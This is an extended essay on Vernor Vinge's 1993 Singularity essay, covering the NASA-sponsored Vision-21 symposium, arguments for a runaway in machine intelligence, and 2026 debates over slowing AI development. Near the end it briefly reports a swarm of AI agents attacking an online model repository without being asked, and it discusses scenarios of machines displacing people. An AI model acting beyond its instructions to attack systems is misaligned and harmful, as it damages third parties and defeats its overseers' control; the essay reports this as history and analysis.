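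Vinge and Minsky also disagreed about self-awareness and about what stood in the way of machine minds. Erythrina calls the Mailman's self-awareness "the triumph of it all", whereas Minsky thought that even people are much less self-aware than they believe. In the novella the obstacle is computing power, and the Mailman is slow because the networks can't run him any faster. Minsky thought hardware was becoming a minor problem, since memory that had cost a million dollars in the 1960s by then cost a hundred. He thought people still lacked most of the knowledge needed to make machines intelligent. He hardly discusses the Mailman's delay, although it is the only idea for which Vinge cites the novella in his 1993 essay.

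### Did the novella influence research?

"True Names" seems to have given Minsky a vivid way to present ideas he already had. He told readers of the afterword that he was compressing arguments from a forthcoming book, *The Society of Mind*. He also used much of the same material in an after-dinner speech at the 1985 Personal Computer Forum, according to ^z (2024), in *MarvinMinskySpeaks*. The printed afterword ends by recommending that AI research look for ways to connect structures with functions through symbols, "as Vinge's fantasy suggests". In the online revision, Minsky describes this as the focus of his own research and no longer mentions Vinge. He also cut the frog and the discussion of Erythrina's copy, and the argument works without them.

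In the 1993 essay, Vinge cites Minsky's *The Society of Mind* when he suggests that a mind far beyond ours would probably be a society "with some very competent components". Minsky's components are too simple to understand anything by themselves, but Vinge imagines that some could be as intelligent as people and still do routine work inside a larger mind.

Abbate argues that Minsky turns Vinge's picture of people working with computers into "a blueprint" for building an intelligent machine. That is too strong. Minsky thinks icons are useful because they hide how the things behind them work, so an engineer can't learn how to build a mind just from knowing that minds use icons.

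She has much better evidence for the novella's influence on virtual worlds. The designers of *Habitat*, an online community that Lucasfilm Games created in 1985, named *True Names* as an inspiration and put Vinge's face on the game's currency. Mark Pesce, who helped create VRML, a standard for three-dimensional graphics on the internet, wrote that he was among those who had devoted their careers to realising Vinge's vision. The cypherpunks, programmers who promoted cryptography to protect privacy, valued the story for its politics. In 1992 the computer designer Daniel Hillis recommended it to readers who wanted to know what virtual worlds might be like, but he didn't credit it with inspiring his own machines.

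There is much less evidence that the novella influenced artificial intelligence research. Abbate's closest example is a 2000 paper by Kirstie Bellman and Christopher Landauer, who cited the novella when they argued that virtual worlds would need software agents with more open-ended purposes. They found the story relevant, but they could have reached the same conclusion without it. Abbate names no researcher who built or studied a machine mind differently because of the Mailman.

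## How did a NASA-sponsored symposium come to host the essay?

Schilling (1992), in *Announcement and CFP : Vision-21 Symposium*, introduced Vinge as a mathematician and science fiction writer, and named the novella "True Names" and *A Fire Upon the Deep* as his work. Schilling, who worked at NASA's Lewis Research Center in Cleveland, Ohio, posted the notice to internet discussion groups on graphics and robotics on 11 November 1992. Vinge later dated NASA's request to 1992 or 1993, but he was already on the programme that November, so the request must have reached him by then.

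### A volunteer group at NASA Lewis

Vision-21 was a group of scientists and engineers at Lewis who volunteered their time to discuss far-off ideas. One of them, Marc Millis, explained the group's reasoning in the proceedings, NASA's *Vision-21* (1993). He argued that every technology follows an S-shaped curve. Early work achieves little, then a breakthrough brings rapid progress, and finally the technology nears its physical limits and further effort is mostly wasted. Only a different technology can go further, as steamships did after sail. Millis thought established organisations were badly placed to find the replacement, since all their expertise lay in the old technology. He admitted that nobody could yet trace a breakthrough to the group's discussions.

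The group discouraged criticism. For its smaller meetings at Lewis, it had a worksheet for listeners to note what was positive about an idea, then what was interesting, and only then what was wrong with it. Millis asked people at the symposium to listen as pioneers, not as experts looking for things to fix. Politeness from the engineers there would therefore be poor evidence that they believed Vinge's forecast.

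An earlier symposium, on space travel in the next millennium, met at Lewis in April 1990, and Landis (1991) edited its proceedings, *Vision-21*. Sercel (1990) used the meeting to speculate about industry in space after 2050, in *Industrializing the Near-Earth Asteroids*. The second symposium took place on 30 and 31 March 1993 at the Holiday Inn in Westlake, a suburb of Cleveland. NASA's catalogue entry, *Vision 21* (1993), wrongly puts it at the research centre. The entry gives the meeting's subject as the science and technology that space exploration will need "over the next thousand years".

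The attendance list has about seventy names and is incomplete, since it omits the general chairman, Sheila Bailey. Most of those listed worked at Lewis or for its contractors. Their contributed papers ranged from software for simulating rocket engines to a proposal for surveying and eventually colonising the Milky Way.

### Why the organisers wanted Vinge

The organisers wrote in their foreword that they had chosen four keynote speakers who had each made major contributions to two fields. Hans Moravec of Carnegie Mellon University was a roboticist who had also proposed using tethers for transport in orbit. Carol Stoker of NASA's Ames Research Center studied Mars and worked on remotely controlled robots, and Myron Krueger worked on both the art and the science of virtual reality. The organisers described Vinge as a mathematician, computer scientist and well-known science fiction writer.

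The choice was probably less tidy than that. Schilling's original list did not include Krueger. It had Richard Voss of IBM, whose only credential was fractal geometry. But Schilling mentioned Vinge's fiction from the start, so the organisers evidently wanted him as a novelist as well as a mathematician.

Geoffrey Landis, the symposium's technical chairman, also wrote science fiction. He worked at Lewis for a contractor, Sverdrup Technology, and his story "A Walk in the Sun" had won a Hugo in 1992. The Planetary Society's *Geoffrey Landis* describes him as a science fiction author, scientist and engineer. Landis received the abstracts, moderated the panel, and presumably wrote the poem at the front of the proceedings, since it carries the initials GL.

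The workshop notes list Gerald Nordley, who contributed a paper on propulsion, as a writer. *Gregory Benford tells about DARPA's 100 Year Starship Symposium* includes Nordley, Landis and Vinge among the science fiction writers Benford helped invite to a later meeting on starships. So at least three people on the Vision-21 programme wrote science fiction. The proceedings don't record who suggested Vinge, though Landis is the obvious candidate.

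### The other keynote speakers

Moravec's subject was close to Vinge's. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations a second to match a human retina, and he scaled that up to ten trillion for the whole brain. He expected robots as competent as reptiles between 2000 and 2010, robots that learn like small mammals by 2020, robots that could rehearse their actions in a simulated world by 2030, and robots with human-like reasoning by 2040. He thought machines could replace people in every essential task after 2050.

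Vinge had relied on Moravec's earlier work for his hardware trend. He said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived after 2030, a date by which Moravec expected robots that "may be as smart as monkeys". Both speakers were optimists working from much the same trend, but their forecasts differed by decades.

Stoker had recently been in Antarctica, where her team used an underwater vehicle to explore Lake Hoare beneath three metres of permanent ice. The operator wore a display over the eyes, and the vehicle's camera turned with the operator's head. The vehicle could travel about 330 metres from its hole in the ice, compared with about 30 metres for a diver working safely. Stoker wanted to explore Mars the same way, and she offered this method as an alternative to artificial intelligence because a person supplied the intelligence. Krueger's project didn't need a machine more intelligent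 than its user either. He argued that people would resist virtual reality until it stopped encumbering them, and he wanted cameras that followed the user's movements and displays no heavier than ordinary glasses.

### What the participants made of his talk

Vinge spoke on 30 March and met a group of participants the same day. Tim Sarver-Verhey, an engineer at Lewis, took two short paragraphs of notes. The list of workshops wrongly gives Vinge's employer as the University of California in San Diego.

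The notes contain nothing about the end of the human era. Rob Fisher, a sculptor at Carnegie Mellon, cited his use of powerful computers to design his work as an example of the partnership between people and machines that Vinge had recommended. Vinge agreed and mentioned similar work by others. Sarver-Verhey and a colleague, Peter Michaels, then brought up the internet, and the group discussed whether society might divide into people with access to it and people without. Vinge and Michaels pointed out that public access was growing, and gave the Cleveland Freenet as an example. Sarver-Verhey may have left out a good deal, but from what he recorded, the listeners seem to have taken up the part of the talk closest to their own work.

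The harder questions came up the next day in Moravec's workshop, "Pigs in Cyberspace". Millis, who took the notes, linked the discussion to Vinge's Singularity and asked whether people would survive it or end up as pets or livestock. Moravec assumed that intelligent machines would go on competing because companies would have built them to beat rival products. Participants challenged this, asking why practically immortal minds would keep an instinct for survival. They also wondered whether an enormous collective mind might bog down like a bureaucracy, or whether machines that could give themselves pleasure at will might lose interest in everything else.

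### The panel

Landis put written questions from the audience to all four speakers. One was how an intelligent being could design an algorithm more intelligent than itself. Vinge answered that "the word design has to be weakened". He said nobody can do it if designing something means understanding it as well as a carpenter understands a cabinet. But programmers working on the largest systems were already using their existing tools to produce many partial solutions, discarding the bad ones with other tools and their own gut feeling, and then doing more of whatever had worked. The makers of a mind produced this way would not understand it, even if it were only as clever as a person. Vinge added that parents are in the same position with their children.

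Moravec had some practical evidence for this. He said that in the 1970s researchers wrote robot vision programs by hand and adjusted a few settings at the end. By 1993 computers were about a hundred times faster, and the best programs had several thousand settings, which another program tuned by trial and error.

Vinge's answer shows that there is no contradiction in a mind producing a cleverer one, but it leaves a practical difficulty, because whoever discards the bad solutions must be able to recognise a better mind. A member of the audience made a similar point, comparing people to a rose bush that cannot understand the intelligence of the deer eating it. Moravec replied that a practical test would do, such as winning at chess or in business. Such a test works well where there is a clear winner, but it is less helpful for Landis's example of Einstein, whom people admire for discovering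 relativity rather than for how quickly he did it.

Landis also asked what purpose computers would have once they were smarter than people and factories could produce them. "Competing against each other", said Moravec, and Vinge remarked that Moravec had not said "competing against us". Moravec agreed that people would be "out of the game". He expected companies to automate gradually until they had no human staff, from the president to the sales force. The companies' taxes would support everyone else in retirement. At first the companies would compete for people's money, which they would need to buy land and materials. Later they would move into space, and dealing with humans would become a tiny part of their business.

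Krueger doubted that computers would compete, since they have no drive to reproduce. Moravec replied that they would not need one. As long as companies varied and had room to grow, the ones that expanded most would come to dominate. Vinge thought the makers of the first successful robots would probably have a reason to make them competitive, but he pointed out that competition takes many forms. Bacteria, for example, exchange genes, so a success in one can spread to others without the rest dying out. Moravec's argument from selection is a good answer to Krueger, but it creates a problem for Moravec's own forecast. He did not explain why companies under that pressure would keep paying taxes to support people they no longer needed.

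Towards the end, Landis asked how to overcome the barriers to new technology and get from where we are to where we want to be. Stoker objected. If people were going to build machines within fifty years that would put them out of business, she asked, "is that where we want to be?" Krueger said people would always invent new tasks for themselves. He also said there was a competition to get to the place she didn't want to go, which is close to Vinge's argument that the Singularity was unavoidable. Moravec compared the future to the life of hunter-gatherers, with robots in place of the land. Stoker asked what people would do with infinite free time when machines were better at everything, and Moravec said the machines would become part of the landscape. Vinge took no part in this exchange, although he discussed the same worry at length in his essay.

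For the last question, each speaker wished for one technology. Stoker chose the teleportation booths from Larry Niven's science fiction, Moravec chose time travel, and Krueger wanted to speed up time. Vinge asked for a cheap way to lift cargo into low Earth orbit.

### What NASA's sponsorship meant

Staff at NASA Lewis helped to organise the meeting, which the laboratory sponsored with the Ohio Aerospace Institute, and NASA printed Vinge's essay in a numbered series of conference publications. This support shows that some people at a government laboratory thought he was worth hearing, but it is not evidence that referees had checked his argument. The keynote speakers came by invitation, and Schilling asked other contributors for a one-page abstract, with experimental results "if appropriate". The organisers do not mention peer review in their foreword. In the essay, Vinge thanks John Carroll,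 his colleague at San Diego State, and Howard Davidson of Sun Microsystems for discussing a draft, and mentions a comment from "one of my informal reviewers".

There is no sign that NASA officially endorsed the essay. The organisers said they wanted speculative ideas, and Millis drew a staircase with conjecture, "a wishful vision", on the bottom step, below science, technology and commerce. NASA could also publish material without adopting its conclusions. In another NASA report from this period, about using resources in space, the writers stated that it did not represent official policy. Later descriptions of the essay often leave out these distinctions. Orban writes in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* that Vinge presented the Singularity "at NASA in 1993", which suggests a briefing to the agency rather than a talk at a volunteer group's symposium in a hotel.

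### From the proceedings to the internet

NASA's catalogue dates the proceedings to December 1993. *Whole Earth Review*, a magazine for general readers, printed the essay in its Winter 1993 issue, in "a slightly changed version" according to a note on later copies. The essay therefore reached the public at about the same time as NASA published it in its own series.

The text that Moravec kept on his Carnegie Mellon website is noticeably shorter than the one in the proceedings, and may follow the magazine version. In it, Vinge drops the subtitle, "How to Survive in the Post-Human Era", and a remark that the internet "may run us into the Singularity before anything else". He also drops references to Greg Bear's story, the ban on thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics and a Niven story about immortality. The version for NASA's engineers therefore referred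 to science fiction more than the one that many people later read online.

Vinge kept the copyright but allowed anyone to reproduce the essay for noncommercial purposes, provided they copied all of it, including the permission notice, which made the essay easy to spread and unlikely to be lost. One copy, *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), is a January 2022 printout from another website, now hosted on a site about magnetic resonance imaging. Vinge also noted that he had heard of translations into Belorussian and Punjabi. These are weaker evidence of an international readership than they seem, because their web addresses belong to a web-hosting guide and a discount-code business, which may have published them mainly to gain links.

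## Why did the 1993 essay expect a runaway in intelligence?

Vinge makes the essay's central argument through five claims on its opening pages, though he never sets it out step by step. Together, the claims lead to what he calls a runaway, which Good had named an intelligence explosion.

1. There are several routes to superhuman intelligence. Computers could become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent. Large networks could "wake up" together with their users. The links between people and computers could become so close that the users count as superhuman. Finally, biologists could improve the human brain itself.
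2. Computer hardware will keep improving. Vinge called its progress over the previous few decades "amazingly steady", citing Moravec's book *Mind Children* (1988), and he based his forecast largely on this trend.
3. If people can build a machine equal to a human mind, they will soon be able to build a better one. Vinge said there was "little doubt" of this and gave no further reason.
4. Progress will be much faster once greater-than-human intelligence drives it. His support for this is an analogy with evolution.
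5. This progress will include the creation of still more intelligent entities, on a still shorter time scale. Vinge saw "no reason" why it would not, and quoted Good on machines that design better machines.

None of these claims relies on a story, so this part of the essay is the closest to an ordinary scientific argument, although measurements support only the claim about hardware.

Vinge took the number of routes as another reason for confidence, but having several routes helps only if they can succeed or fail separately. If each of the four had, for illustration, a one in four chance of success, and all were independent, there would be a 68 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. But Vinge says that the three routes involving computers depend largely on better hardware. If those three succeeded or failed together, the chance would drop to 44 per cent.

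### Evolution and imagination

Vinge compared natural selection with human thought. Animals can adapt to problems, he wrote, but often no faster than natural selection works, because "the world acts as its own simulator". A species that lives near cliffs, for example, becomes cautious over many generations, as careless animals fall and leave fewer offspring, while a person can imagine the fall and step back. Vinge thought that asking "what if" lets people solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection. He argued that computers running such simulations much faster still would bring a change as great as the difference between people and the lower animals.

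Vinge defended the analogy in 1998, in an online discussion organised by the economist Robin Hanson. Hanson reports in *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* that thirteen of the 34 people he invited commented, and that Vinge replied to them. After the discussion moved to an email list, Hanson complained that Vinge expected within a few years what most people would accept as possible over a billion years. Hanson took the analogy to mean that progress speeds up when the processors behind it do, and he raised two objections. First, progress accelerated greatly over the last hundred thousand years, until about a century ago, while human brains ran at the same speed. Second, computers then became enormously faster without much increase in the rate of progress, at least as economists measure it.

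Vinge could accept the point about brains, which shows only that other things can speed up progress too. The point about computers is harder to answer, but the best reply is probably that computers did only part of the work. If machines do half of a job and become infinitely fast, the whole job still takes half as long as before, because people have to do the rest. Most of the acceleration would then come late, when machines had taken over nearly everything. This reply preserves the analogy, but it means that machines would have to speed up nearly all of research, including experiments as well as thought. A simulation is only as good as the facts that go into it, and even a very fast mind might have to wait five years to learn what a new drug does after five years.

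### Halving the wait

The speed of a runaway depends on how much each generation of machines shortens the wait for the next. Vinge gave no figures, so the following are only an illustration. Suppose the first superhuman machine takes 18 months to produce its successor, and each later generation takes half as long as the one before. The total time is

18 + 9 + 4.5 + 2.25 + … = 18 / (1 − 1/2) = 36 months.

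An unlimited number of generations fits into three years. The tenth takes about 26 hours and the twentieth about 90 seconds. If each generation is also twice as capable as the one before, capability passes every finite level before the three years are up.

Ordinary exponential growth always stays finite. If each generation took the full 18 months to double capability, capability would be four times as great after 36 months and about a thousand times as great after 15 years. Shorter waits wouldn't necessarily change this. If they fell from 18 months to a half of that, then a third, then a quarter and so on, growth would be faster than exponential, but the total wait would still increase without limit, so there would be no date by which infinitely many generations had passed. Vinge said only that the time scale would be "still-shorter", which doesn't imply that anything becomes infinite, and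 he called the process "an exponential runaway".

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguishes a speed explosion from an intelligence explosion. He traces the halving argument to a 1985 article about processors by the AI researcher Ray Solomonoff. If human-level machines design faster processors and then run on them, each design cycle takes less time than the last. Chalmers calls this a speed explosion. Either explosion could happen without the other, since machines might become faster without becoming more intelligent, or the reverse. He accepts that physics would stop either process before infinity, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

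A mathematical singularity, a point where a function stops behaving smoothly, need not involve infinity either. The graph of |x|, the size of x without its sign, has a sharp corner at zero. The function's value there is 0, but it has no single slope, so extending the line from the left would give the wrong value at every point to the right of the corner.

In his 1998 replies, Vinge wrote that he had never claimed that anything would become infinite. He had chosen the word "singularity" for "the idea of a place where a smooth simple model fails" and a more complicated description becomes necessary. He agreed with one commentator that the suggestion of infinity was probably the name's greatest weakness. The objection that nothing physical can grow forever therefore doesn't apply to his argument. Even a runaway that stopped after a few generations could invalidate every forecast that assumes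 people will be making the important decisions.

### Weak and strong superhumanity

Vinge distinguished weak superhumanity, in which a human-equivalent mind only runs faster, from strong superhumanity, in which a mind differs from ours in kind. At a million times human speed, the figure Vinge used, a weakly superhuman mind would live through a year in about 32 seconds. He found it hard to say precisely what strong superhumanity would be like, and asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would reach any human insight after a thousand years of "doggy living". He evidently doubted it, but thought the result might differ if someone cleverly rewired the dog's mind first.

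He applied the same distinction to uploads, human minds copied into computers. In a message that Hanson forwarded to the email list in September 1998, Vinge wrote that faster uploads would seem superhuman to the outside world but "would not become much greater within themselves".

Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind shows a gap in the argument for a runaway. The analogy with evolution concerns only faster simulation, so by itself it supports only weak superhumanity. But Vinge thought that our best guesses about the world after the Singularity would come from thinking about strong superhumanity, so he needs some way for faster minds to become smarter ones. The obvious way is research. A community of very fast human-level minds might work out in a few weeks how to rewire themselves, since people, unlike dogs, already study minds and build computers.

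It is less clear whether fast research would be enough. The writer Max More, who took part in the 1998 discussion, found human-level AI fairly plausible but superintelligence much more remote. Vinge replied that most people he met had more trouble believing in the human-level machine. That may be true, but what people find hard to believe doesn't show which step is more difficult.

### Why it might never happen

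Vinge also considered the possibility that the Singularity would never happen. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle without explaining their arguments. Penrose holds that human thought depends on physical processes that no computer program can reproduce. Searle argues that a program could give all the right answers without understanding them, just as a man who knows no Chinese could answer questions in Chinese by following a rulebook.

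Vinge replied by describing a workshop that the computer company Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. The participants generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological substrates. But the workshop was called "How We Will Build a Machine that Thinks", and Vinge conceded that its title made the result easy to guess. The participants' agreement shows what a sympathetic group believed, but it leaves both arguments unanswered.

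Chalmers has better replies to Penrose and Searle. If Penrose is right, engineers might still build intelligent machines that use the same physical processes as the brain rather than ordinary computation. If Searle is right, a machine that behaved superintelligently would still transform the world, whether or not it had a mind. Searle's argument counts against Vinge's picture of computers that are "awake", but much less against the runaway, because a machine that understands nothing might still design a better machine.

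A third doubt came from workshop participants who suspected that single neurons compute far more than researchers generally believed. If they were right, computers might be short of the brain's raw processing power by a factor of ten billion. One of the papers Vinge cited for this view models computation in the protein scaffolding inside the cell. Most participants, however, accepted Moravec's estimate that computers would match the brain's raw processing power in ten to forty years, and a few thought the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand.

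If computing power doubles every two years, the thousandfold improvement in the lower estimate takes about 20 years and the ten-billionfold improvement in the higher one about 66, so complicated neurons would delay the Singularity by roughly half a century but not prevent it. To explain why it might never happen, Vinge also had to suppose that hardware growth would level off in the early 2000s because people could not automate the increasingly complex work of designing it.

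By 1998 Vinge had come to see software as the most likely barrier to the Singularity. In his replies to Hanson's commentators, he imagined analysts in 2050 explaining why it had been obvious all along that the Singularity could not happen. He gave them a law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law". Moore's Law describes the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. Under Murphy's Counterpoint, the maximum effectiveness of a software system rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's power. Each doubling of that power adds the same fixed amount to the maximum, so exponential growth in hardware produces only linear growth in what software can do.

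Vinge didn't claim the law was true, and he called his statement of it "a bungle" because he had not said how to measure effectiveness. The law still points to a serious weakness in the 1993 essay, where he measured the hardware and largely assumed that the software would follow. Chalmers made the same criticism in 2010, writing that software was the biggest bottleneck and that hardware trends were a poor guide. Vinge took the danger seriously too, and in September 1998 he ranked a failure to manage software complexity second among the outcomes he would bet on, after a very rapid takeoff.

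He also suggested a symptom to watch for. If programmers kept to deterministic engineering, specifying exactly what a system will do, he would bet on Murphy's Counterpoint. If they turned to less predictable, biological methods for very powerful systems, he thought the Singularity was likely. Developers now train the leading AI systems, which are large artificial neural networks, instead of writing out their rules, so this symptom, at least, supports Vinge's expectation.

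### Chalmers's version of the argument

Chalmers restated the case for a runaway as a series of steps, so that opponents would have to say which one they reject. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. He argues that there will be AI before long, that AI will soon lead to AI+, and that AI+ will soon lead to AI++. Each step has the condition "absent defeaters", meaning that nothing stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others. He allows far more time than Vinge did, since by "before long" he means within centuries and by "soon" he means within decades.

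Chalmers gives the reason, which Vinge left out, for expecting human-level machines to lead to superhuman ones. His argument depends on people building the first human-level machine by an extendible method, one they can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Machine learning probably qualifies, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer. Ordinary human reproduction doesn't, and neither does copying a brain into a computer, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer than the original. Vinge's "little doubt" about the step to superhuman machines is therefore reasonable for some ways of building a mind but not for others. Chalmers adds that copied brains could still help researchers find an extendible method.

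The argument for a runaway depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, the claim that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, intelligence is more than 100 times its original level after 49 generations. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10 per cent to 5 to 2.5 and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 per cent above where it started. Every machine designs a better one in both cases, so we can't infer which to expect from Good's observation that a cleverer machine can improve on its own design.

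Chalmers expects something closer to steady growth. He points out that fairly small differences in ability among people can produce huge differences in what they design, and compares Alan Turing, who helped invent the computer, with an average person who invents nothing important. This is some evidence that ability matters a great deal. But Turing had a scientific education and other people's mathematics to build on, and the computer did not immediately start designing better computers by itself, which the proportionality thesis requires.

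Even if design ability explodes, other abilities may not. Machines might become better at programming without becoming much better at science, politics or making people happy. Chalmers calls this a correlation obstacle. He thinks it is less serious than it looks, because a machine that was brilliant at design but lacked some other ability might still be able to build a system that had it.

The defeaters come from outside the argument. War could destroy the necessary technology, or energy could run out. Prinz (2013) thinks the most serious problem with Chalmers's case is that human life may end long before anyone creates a singularity. Chalmers considers a lack of motivation a more likely defeater. People might decide against building such machines, or ban them, or the machines might see no advantage in creating their own successors. When he discussed this at the West Point military academy,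 the cadets and staff agreed that the American government would not try to prevent the development of AI, because a foreign power would then get it first. Vinge had given the same reason for thinking that laws against such technology would not work.

### Does AI research feed back on itself?

AI companies now use their own systems to speed up research, so economists can try to measure the feedback that Vinge and Chalmers had to imagine. They usually call it recursive self-improvement, though they disagree about how much that covers. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* uses the term only for an AI system that designs and develops its successor fully autonomously, and says "We are not there yet".

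*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) rejects Good's claim that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines. Its models use elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one thing changes when another rises by one per cent. If A is the efficiency of AI algorithms and the amount of human research stays the same, the outcome depends on how much a one per cent rise in A increases the speed at which A improves. The table shows what happens in three cases, with A starting at 1 and time in arbitrary units. The formulas are the simplest illustrations of each case.

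| Elasticity | A after time t | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | (1 + t/2)² | A keeps rising, but its percentage growth rate falls |
| 1 | e^t | A grows exponentially at a steady rate |
| 2 | 1/(1 − t) | Growth accelerates, and A becomes infinite at t = 1 |

In most industries the elasticity is well below 1, because the easy discoveries come first and later ones take more work. AI may be different because it has a second loop, in which better algorithms produce more capable models and those models help to find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the effect of algorithms on capability multiplied by the effect of capability on research. Cunningham and colleagues add it to the ordinary effect of earlier discoveries on later ones. Suppose the ordinary effect is 0.3, and a one per cent gain in algorithms makes models 0.5 per cent more capable. If a one per cent gain in capability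 speeds up research by one per cent, the total is 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8, and the acceleration dies out. If it speeds up research by two per cent, the total is 1.3 and the acceleration sustains itself.

They then made a rough estimate from real data, measuring capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, published by the research group Epoch AI. For the acceleration to sustain itself, each extra point on the index would have to make AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. Engineers' reports of how much AI helps them suggest that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since the first coding agents appeared. That is too low for a runaway, but it seems to be rising.

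The gap between 9 and 15 per cent deserves caution. In a note published by the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and describe it as a first draft. They discuss several reasons an acceleration might fade, including shortages of data and computing power, but don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming.

Computing power is a particularly important case because AI researchers need it both to run experiments and to run the models that help them. According to *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), the answer to the title's question depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. If cleverer researchers can learn the same things from fewer experiments, the loop can continue. If every new idea needs a large test, even a million tireless researchers will soon be waiting for the same machines.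 The dispute over Vinge's analogy is similar, except that the bottleneck there is a drug trial rather than chips.

Opinion outside these papers is just as divided. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts that friction will make progress look more linear than exponential, because adding agents to a problem also adds repetition and waste. The economics blogger Noah Smith, on Noahpinion, quotes a METR report's guess that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of a recent acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but warns that the report depends on data the public cannot see. He also describes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's argument that AI research resembles mathematics, where AI improved very quickly because it could practise on problems with checkable answers. This is a good reason to expect rapid gains on well-defined research tasks, but a weaker reason to expect them in choosing which questions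 are worth asking.

Measuring research by the amount of work done can also hide the problem of the fast dog. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) notes that, under a standard model, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. Tadepalli finds this implausible, and separates efficiency, the research that AI produces with a given amount of computing power, from capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all. Gains in efficiency alone might only give the dog more years to think. Researchers also have no agreed measure of how much AI research is now done by machines, so it is hard to tell how far either kind of gain has gone.

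## Did Vinge present the Singularity as a promise or a threat?

Vinge's argument for a runaway doesn't settle whether one would be desirable. Despite his "rampant technological optimism", Vinge admitted that he would sometimes feel more comfortable viewing these events from a thousand years away "instead of twenty". After describing the runaway in the 1993 essay, he asks whether people could prevent or control the Singularity and what life after it would be like. He describes a terrible outcome and a wonderful one, and finds that they have much in common.

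### Could anyone stop it?

Vinge wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He thought work towards it would continue even if every government understood the danger and was in "deadly fear" of it. He reasoned that if one side held back, another would go ahead, so a ban would only change who built the machine. The officials in "Bookworm, Run!" have the same worry about a rival going ahead.

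Game theorists call a situation like this a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two developers can each race or hold back. If both hold back, each scores 3, and if both race, each scores 2. If only one races, it scores 4 and the other scores 1. These scores are only an illustration, as Vinge gave no figures. Each developer does better by racing, whatever the other does, so both race and score 2, though they would each have scored 3 if both had held back.

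A law or treaty that takes more than one point from anyone who races would reverse the choice. So would a belief that the winner will die along with everyone else. This makes Vinge's remark about "deadly fear" puzzling, since a government that expected victory to be fatal would have little reason to compete. He partly answers this elsewhere in the essay, where he expects the decisive step to surprise even the researchers, who might think they were "just tweaking some parameters". If nobody can tell which advance will be fatal, each will look like another ordinary advantage. This is a good answer as long as tests can't reveal the danger beforehand.

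Vinge later showed some suspicion of his own conclusion. In the 1998 discussion that Hanson organised, one commentator argued that the Singularity was both good and nearly inevitable. Vinge wanted to agree, but he pointed out that many successful ideologies had paired those two claims, whether or not they were true. He also imagined two states, each convinced that the first to achieve superintelligence would win a final victory. In the last hours of their race, both would take very big risks, which he thought might cause human extinction. He hoped for a slow transition because it would be much safer. In the 1993 essay, however, he discussed only whether people could forbid the technology, not whether they could slow it down.

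### The attempt to slow down in 2026

Dario Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, called for a slowdown that September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. His two reasons were that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models, without being asked to. He wanted outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, the companies of democratic countries to coordinate their pace, and governments to seek a wider agreement that included authoritarian states.

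Amodei accepts much of Vinge's reasoning about competition. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thought authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He concluded that developers should slow down but not stop. By then, Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the first large stage of training, for its next model from November to January. It had also adopted a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on later ones, with an exception for safety work. Amodei wanted a law requiring a wait of 60 to 90 days.

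These decisions count against the idea that no competitor will ever hold back. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei called the six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, relayed a Reuters report that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news, though one morning's price is weak evidence about the long-term cost.

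Other events that autumn fit Vinge's expectations better. Altman at OpenAI, Musk at xAI and Demis Hassabis at Google DeepMind all supported the September appeal, but Freedom Bunker reports that Google then released four frontier models between mid-October and 18 November. Google evidently hadn't slowed its releases, though it wasn't taking advantage of Anthropic's announcement, which came later. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge* notes that Anthropic also kept announcing more powerful models after September. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would reduce misuse but would not prevent a runaway inside a laboratory.

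Governments were less receptive than the companies. The blogger Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. Both reactions support Vinge's belief that states would compete. They don't test his stronger claim that states would do so even in deadly fear, because neither government seemed very frightened. The White House took steps towards a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, but a hotline wouldn't oblige anyone to slow down.

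By Amodei's own figures, one country can gain little time by waiting. He hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical levels of capability, but he put the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. Four 90-day waits would use up almost a year if each delayed progress by its full length, though the real loss would be smaller because other research could continue. Even so, American companies couldn't wait a year or two and stay ahead unless Chinese developers also slowed down or lost ground, so Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei allows.

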